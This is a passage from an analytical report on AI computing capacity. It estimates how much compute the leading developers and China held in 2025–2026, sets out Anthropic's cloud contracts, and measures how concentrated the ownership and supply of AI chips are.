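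SpaceXAI's computing use is much easier to estimate because almost all its chips were at the two Colossus sites and no other company was renting them in 2025. The sites had 554,000 H100e, and smaller sites and rented chips added perhaps 61,000. There is about a one-in-three chance that SpaceX had already switched on part of the next group of chips.

### The five developers compared

| Developer | Main evidence | Median H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
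|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power it disclosed | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Share of Google's fleet | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Power estimated by OpenAI | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Share of Meta's fleet | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Chips at its own sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

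Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000, when it launched its database of chip users in September. OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank. Anthropic almost certainly had less computing power than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If owners take one quarter to install their chips, the world had 16 million H100e running, and the five used 38% of it. With a two-quarter delay, the world total falls to 12 million, but Google and Meta also had fewer chips running, so the five would have used about 5.7 million, or 47%. Adding the most that Microsoft might have been using to run OpenAI's models raises their share to about 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five "probably" used less than half is therefore reasonable, though it depends on how quickly owners install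 their chips.

Cloud customers used a large part of the rest. They include smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and businesses that use AI for images, biology or robotics. Advertising and recommendation systems also need a lot of compute. The systems that choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram are large models with the same basic design as language models. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% yearly rise in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so it has good reason to keep giving these systems chips.

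### How much changed in 2026

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

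Estimating how many chips this bill covers is harder than it was for 2025 because prices have risen. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of the total went on short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). As an indication of how much more, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e from October. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than two and a half times what OpenAI seems to have paid in late 2025.

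At the 2025 price of $1.03 an hour, Anthropic's third-quarter bill would cover 4.4 million H100e. If the short-term part cost $4.50 an hour instead, the bill would cover only 2.7 million. Both numbers are rough, and some of the money went to things other than chips, but an analyst who used the 2025 price could easily overstate Anthropic's fleet by more than half.

Anthropic's IPO filing also showed how it uses compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27% of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill. Most of the rest went to research and development. OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. A developer in Anthropic's position can move chips from research to serving customers when demand jumps, but this delays its next models.

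OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony cited by Epoch AI. That is about three times the 2025 bill and averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was nearly 80% of that average. In 2025, Anthropic's bill was 42% of OpenAI's, so the gap in spending has narrowed quickly. The gap in chips may have narrowed less, because Anthropic bought so much expensive short-term capacity. OpenAI has added suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expected their joint share of the world's compute to keep rising.

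SpaceX rents computing to competitors of its own lab, SpaceXAI, which reduces what SpaceXAI can use. Anthropic took over Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, in May and also rents part of Colossus 2. Google rents about as much as Colossus 1 holds, and the startup Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for a smaller share. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the two sites had around 1.4 million H100e in total. Anthropic expects its payments to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, which would rent about 940,000 H100e at Google's price. If SpaceX added no chips after September, SpaceXAI would then have about 130,000 H100e left, far fewer than it had a year earlier. It could have more if Anthropic pays a higher price per chip than Google. SpaceX is also still building, and Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

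### Signed contracts and running chips

Headlines about compute deals usually give the total value of a developer's purchase agreements, which often span many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments totaled $900.9 billion in the November 10 version of its filing. Only $70.7 billion of that, about 8%, falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

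Some of the money may never be paid. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. But the total excludes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, whose price depends on how much the suppliers deliver.

Estimates based on deals announced in gigawatts need the same care. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon was for up to 5 gigawatts, which would be almost 3.8 million H100e at Trainium2's efficiency. The target for 2026 was 1 gigawatt, or about 750,000 H100e. In the first half of the year, the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 H100e. Deliveries can also be late. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

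Spending is better evidence of current computing use than a contract, and power or chips confirmed at a working site are better still. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 is weaker evidence than any of these, because it depends on suppliers building several times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Who can cancel

The IPO filing describes the terms of Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts:

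| Supplier | Amount | Period | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Google that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Amazon that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach by Microsoft, and can cancel any capacity not delivered |
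| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage" (quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner 2026). If it uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it generally pays the difference. By contrast, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back with little or no notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

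The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon are about 19% of the future business Amazon's cloud division has under contract, so cutting Anthropic off would put a large part of that income at risk.

SpaceX has more freedom to leave, since it can end the agreements by giving notice. The first of its two agreements could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this is before Anthropic gets the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's. If SpaceX left at the first opportunity, Anthropic would probably have to buy more short-term compute at high prices, slow its research or limit what customers can use.

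Several suppliers also lend to Anthropic or invest in it, sometimes with conditions tied to compute. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, part of which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion to cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

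Anthropic now needs this money less. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But cash cannot make an unfinished data center available sooner, so in 2027 Anthropic will depend on its suppliers mainly to deliver chips on time, and on SpaceX to keep renting to it until those chips arrive.

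## Estimating how much computing China has

Two public estimates of China's compute at the end of 2025 differ by a factor of almost three. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, or a little over 1 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 2.8 million, or 14%.

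Most of the difference comes from what they count. Epoch AI counts chips that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, while ChinaTalk tries to count everything Chinese companies can use:

| Source of compute | Median H100e | 90% interval | Included by Epoch AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million | Yes |
| Domestic chips | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million | Only Huawei's, 0.70 million |
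| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million | No |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

In ChinaTalk's estimate, legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's total. The match confirms little, because ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI's sales data. The other 1.68 million H100e come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rented chips.

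A comparison of owners has to exclude rented chips, because they belong to cloud companies such as Oracle and are already counted in those companies' totals. That leaves about 1.81 million H100e in China, or 9% of the world's compute, which is less than Meta alone owned and about as much as OpenAI used. The total that includes rented chips is a better guide to what Chinese developers can train and run.

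ChinaTalk's interval for the total is probably too wide. Its lower end is the sum of the four estimates' lower ends, and its upper end is the sum of their upper ends, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the interval is closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

### The parts that nobody can count well

For the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024, ChinaTalk uses the median estimate of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gives a 90% interval of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's own simulation gives 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of a single case involving $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Since one news story raised the estimate by 30%, another could easily raise it again. Epoch AI agrees that the volumes may be significant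 but thinks they are far too small to close the gap with the American hyperscalers.

The estimate for rented chips relies on reports about individual projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for unreported projects. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The rented chips' distance from China probably matters little for large training runs, because during training the chips in a data center mostly exchange results with each other. ChinaTalk argues that network delays make the chips unsuitable for such runs, but Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

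H100e can also mislead for the chips inside China. It can understate Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with US rules. China's 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of its legally imported compute. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is so fast that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. H100e can overstate Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's tests put it at about 60%, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). At 60%, China's 650,000 Ascend 910Cs would count as 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

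### Working back from what China's AI does

ChinaTalk checked its total by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services need. It estimates that inference uses 237,000 H100e at any given moment. Businesses that pay for access to models account for about 50,000 of these. ChinaTalk had little Chinese data on this use and assumed it was 40% of the American level. Casual users add little, since 300 million people who send a few short requests a day need only about 1,000 H100e.

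Chips that serve users are idle some of the time. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, it starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. It adds 50% to account for suspected underreporting by Chinese developers, then scales up to cover the country's other developers. The result is 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, that work requires about 128,000 H100e.

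The last step divides the sum by the share of China's whole fleet in use, which ChinaTalk assumes is 20%:

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This estimate matches the count of chips, but it depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. At 30%, the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10%, it would be 5.6 million. ChinaTalk based that range on conversations and other people's estimates.

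The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 559,000 H100e it divides by 20% already include idle chips. The chips in use are the 237,000 for inference and a yearly average of about 34,000 for training (298 million ÷ 8,760 hours). Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The check therefore can't show whether Epoch AI's total or ChinaTalk's is closer to what China uses.

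### The Chinese government's figures

China's National Data Administration publishes a total for "intelligent" computing, which means computing for AI. It was 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. The figure is for 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit speed:

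(1.59 × 10²¹) ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

At 16 bits, the official total falls between Epoch AI's estimate and the 1.81 million H100e that ChinaTalk places in China. That is about right for a national total, which would exclude chips rented abroad, though there is no obvious reason to leave out smuggled ones. People sometimes describe the figure as a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, but the total would then be lower, and it would fall to 0.8 million if every chip's speed were for 8-bit numbers.

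Other official figures, converted in the same way, show how the total changed:

| Date | Official total, million petaFLOPS | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| End of June 2026 | 2.19 or 2.40 | 2.2 or 2.4 |

The earliest figure comes from *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the government research institute CAICT, and the March figure comes from the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The state news agency Xinhua reported the lower of the two June 2026 figures from a government press conference, and Internet Info Agency (2026) quoted the higher one from the head of the National Institute of Data Development.

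The doubling in the second half of 2025 is suspicious because it implies that China added 0.8 million H100e in six months. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in the whole year, worth at most 0.6 million H100e, and legal imports from Nvidia had almost stopped. Smuggled chips and older chips installed late could explain some of the increase, but officials probably also began to count more data centers. The 177% yearly growth that Xinhua reported for June 2026 includes this jump, so it is a poor measure of how fast China is adding chips.

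Another widely quoted comparison gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the world's AI computing in May 2025. It comes from a separate Epoch AI dataset that sorts large computing clusters by location, not owner, so chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share. The dataset also covers only clusters that researchers could identify, which make up roughly 10% to 20% of the world's total performance. China's 15% is therefore its share of the known clusters and can't be compared with the 5% of all leading AI chips that it owned.

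### What individual Chinese companies have

No public estimate divides the Chinese total among buyers, but some companies have disclosed enough to give an idea of their position.

Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, or about $11 billion, compared with Meta's $72 billion. This was only 3% more than Tencent spent the year before and less than it had planned. According to China Securities Journal (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had wanted to buy AI chips but could not get them for a long time. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure rose to 31.9 billion yuan, 61% above its quarterly average for 2025.

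ByteDance has the best-documented access to chips abroad. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is the size of ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ByteDance and Tencent are the first Chinese companies known to have received Nvidia's H200s. American licenses reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 of them (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each allowance would exceed the estimated capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger.

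ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Baidu's chip division has sold about 200,000, equivalent to 25,800 H100s. These figures cover sales to all customers, so they don't measure how much compute either company has.

DeepSeek has disclosed details of individual training runs but not how many chips it has. About 2,000 Nvidia H800s could have completed the V3 run in two months. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the company has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chips reports that DeepSeek tried to train a later model on them but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

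The state telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also run AI data centers, but neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk estimates their holdings separately.

Huawei is the easiest to observe because it has built large sites of its own. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its Inner Mongolia site has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. Work began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. To judge whether a building is running, Epoch AI looks for water vapor above its cooling towers and for the colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images.

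SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger but only about seven times as much power. Colossus 2 has almost 1,200 H100e per megawatt and Horinger has about 480, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. The last building would add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, which is less compute per megawatt than the site has now.

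Chinese announcements usually give the number of chips. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips. ChinaTalk counts Chinese chips at about 0.13 to 0.77 H100e each, so 100,000 chips could be worth anything from 13,000 to 77,000 H100e.

### What the United States has allowed China to buy

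China's legal imports have depended mainly on which Nvidia chips the US government allowed at the time:

| Period | Best Nvidia chip China could buy | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 chips (62,000 H100e) |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 chips (155,000 H100e) |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million chips (224,000 H100e) |
| April to July 2025 | None without a license | Almost none |
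| July to December 2025 | H20, with a license | About $50 million in one quarter |
| January to November 2026 | H200, with a license | $2.4 billion in one quarter |
| Since November 17, 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 | None expected |

The controls of October 7, 2022 restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed. A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the slower H20 to comply.

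Since November 2023, Chinese companies have also needed an American license to buy advanced chips for their data centers in other countries. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the American government restated this rule in May 2026. Under the controls, Chinese companies could still rent those chips from foreign owners, which helps explain why rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total.

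In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 too. Nvidia said in July that it would receive them, but the large orders never came. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter it reported that November, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China to half the amount its maker ships to American customers, and requires buyers to screen who uses the chips remotely. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed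 through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

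At $25,000 to $32,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 75,000 to 96,000 chips. McGuire had warned that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were about 3% of that number, so the policy he criticized has changed China's total compute very little.

A day before Nvidia confirmed the halt, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. The rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If data centers comply, the U.S. government will learn how much compute Chinese companies rent, the figure ChinaTalk was least able to estimate.

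### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has also limited chip imports. James reports that the government approves H200 imports case by case, and that most of the chips allotted to ByteDance and Tencent must stay outside the mainland.

Protecting domestic chipmakers appears to be at least part of the reason China restricts imports of Nvidia chips. In December 2025 McGuire argued that China's refusal to let companies buy the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but Beijing kept restricting imports of the better H200 for months after Washington had approved it. The policy seriously hurts Chinese AI developers, because domestic chipmakers can't yet supply enough to replace what Nvidia would sell.

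### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. It supplies data fast enough to keep that part busy. Only a few companies make it well, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the restriction took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

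Its estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much depends on memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These rows add up to 1.5 million chips, or 867,000 H100e, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI gives. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by compute. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's by compute.

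Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using slower memory. Huawei designed these chips, called the 950PR, for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Writing the answer depends more on memory speed, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to that stage.

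Chip manufacturing is the other constraint. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new chips, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that under half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Larger chips are more likely to contain defects, which may be why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 a smaller arithmetic part than the 910C. As a result, the newer chip does less 8-bit arithmetic.

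### Whether the gap will narrow

The best argument that China will catch up concerns memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is quickly expanding its HBM production. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM, and splits Nvidia's lead into how much usable memory it has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output

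2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

Huawei's disadvantage in memory would shrink by a factor of almost seven in two years. If China's HBM production then grew as fast as Epoch AI considers possible, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028.

Huawei could also get more performance from each chip. It plans systems that link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The chips in Huawei's systems can't all exchange data at full speed, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the systems perform. Its software is less mature than Nvidia's, but the chip shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to help improve it.

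Nvidia's chips are improving too, so the gap could widen in the meantime. Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one at 16-bit arithmetic, down from roughly ten times in 2018. Nvidia has since concentrated on 4-bit arithmetic, where its B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects a lead of about 17.5 times in 2027. The 4-bit comparison exaggerates the change for work that needs more precise numbers, but developers are moving to shorter formats. Huawei plans to stack layers of arithmetic circuits in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia will probably do so in 2028, with smaller transistors.

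McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls, reached a similar conclusion. In his more generous scenario, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, which together provide 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI used a different method, based on memory supply, but both analyses relied on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. McGuire also found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

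China's share of the world's AI compute probably fell in the first half of 2026, even by the government's own figures. The official total rose by 37% or 51% in those six months, depending on which June figure is right, while the world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, or about 61% every six months.

Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other chip designers in both countries. ChinaTalk estimates that other Chinese designers account for over a fifth of China's domestic compute, and American companies also use Google's and Amazon's chips. Policy changes could also alter China's total faster than any new factory could. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up over a third of the compute China can use, and strict enforcement of November's remote-access rule could remove much of that rented compute well before Chinese memory production catches up.

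## Measuring how concentrated computing is

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-five share. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71% of the world's compute. This figure doesn't show how evenly the compute is divided among the five. It would be 71% if each company owned 14.2%, or if one owned 55% and the other four owned 4% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes those cases. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all companies in a market, so a large company adds far more to it than several small ones with the same combined share. A monopoly scores 10,000. The five equal owners would contribute about 1,010 points and the unequal five about 3,090.

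The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classifies a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

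### Three markets

The verdict on computing depends on which companies and chips belong to the market. The end-2025 estimates allow three versions:

| Market | Largest shares | HHI from those companies |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, by owner | Google 25%, Microsoft 16%, Amazon 13%, Meta 12%, Oracle 5% | 1,220 |
| All running AI chips, by user | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7%, Meta Superintelligence Labs 6%, SpaceXAI 4% | 330 |
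| Only the compute of those five developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta Superintelligence Labs 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | 2,210 |

For owners, the sum is

25² + 16² + 13² + 12² + 5² ≈ 1,220

The other 29% of chips adds little to the index, because no other owner seems to have more than about 5%. Even if companies of that size held that entire 29%, the index would reach only about 1,360.

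The index for users is based on an estimate of 16 million H100e running, assuming installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, only 12 million were running and the index rises to about 580, or somewhat less if Google's and Meta's labs also had fewer chips running. Even if the remaining 62% of running chips all belonged to users as large as OpenAI, the index would be under 1,000.

Only the third market is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. A market of five companies scores at least 2,000, the score when their shares are equal, so an analyst who counts only five developers will find high concentration by this measure whatever their exact shares. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982 until the agencies' 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800. Under the 2010 threshold, none of the three markets would be highly concentrated.

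Whether a merger passes a concentration test can depend on how the market is defined. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares, so a merger of Anthropic and SpaceXAI would add about 400 points if the market is the five developers, but only about 60 if it is all users of running chips.

Each definition suits a different governance question. Ownership matters for rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers or cut some off. The share of all running chips indicates how much of the world's AI a rule for frontier developers would reach, which is 38% if chips take one quarter to install. The five-developer market suits questions about the most capable models, such as how many companies would have to agree to a pause in training.

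### Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

The companies that supply the chips are far more concentrated than those that buy them. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's compute, and that share alone adds about 3,900 points to the concentration index. Google and Amazon kept nearly all their own chips through 2025. Excluding those chips, Nvidia supplied about 83% of the compute that outside buyers could purchase, which adds 6,900 points.

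Further up the supply chain, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that TSMC had about 90% of its market and that SK Hynix, a Korean company, had about 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the chips and joins them to their memory. Dean expected this joining step and the memory supply to limit AI chip production through 2027. A government that wants to control where AI chips go therefore has only a few companies to supervise at this level.

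A supplier with a large market share does not always charge as much as it could. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dylan Patel*, 2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that memory companies were raising prices very quickly and TSMC only slowly. He said that TSMC has a larger market share than the memory makers but captures much less of the value.

### Why computing concentrates

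Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and each extra user then costs relatively little. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, identify this cost structure as a classic cause of concentration. Patel's figures give a sense of scale. He says Anthropic trained its Mythos model on under 200 megawatts for about two months, not counting later reinforcement learning, and that compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. At $13 million,

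200 × $13 million × 2/12 ≈ $430 million

That cost comes to 43 cents per user for a developer with a billion users, or $43 per user for one with 10 million. Research costs even more. Patel estimates that the leading developers have used about half of their compute for research, a tenth for developing the final models and the rest for inference.

Large companies can also borrow more cheaply. Patel says Meta recently paid 5% to 6% interest, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay Broadcom 9%. On a loan of $42 billion, the difference is $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion a year. An ordinary cloud company must sign up a customer before lenders will finance a data center, but Meta and SpaceX are large enough to build first and decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out at a high price.

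Designing chips in-house lowers costs further, as it has for Google, but few companies do it on a large scale. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon.

When companies reserve data center capacity early, less is left for developers who arrive later. By October 2026, data center customers had signed just under $1 trillion of non-cancelable leases that year, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026). A new developer can still buy capacity from a company that reserved it earlier, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but at a much higher price.

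Cloud companies have also traded money and access to chips for influence over AI developers. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, describes the best-known deal. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits in OpenAI. In return it became OpenAI's only cloud supplier and gained an exclusive license to use OpenAI's models in its own products. It would also receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that. Corrigan argues that Microsoft could not have won these terms without a cloud that OpenAI badly needed. OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Oracle, Google and Amazon, so Microsoft is no longer its only supplier.

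### What works against concentration

Nvidia has reason to spread its chips among more buyers, because Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, make competing chips. In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hates the idea of hyperscalers owning everything, so he directs scarce chips to smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Crusoe and urges investors to back less established AI developers.

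So far this has not stopped the hyperscalers' share from growing. The smaller clouds are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI notes that Meta rents from CoreWeave, and that Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and then rents them out to its own customers.

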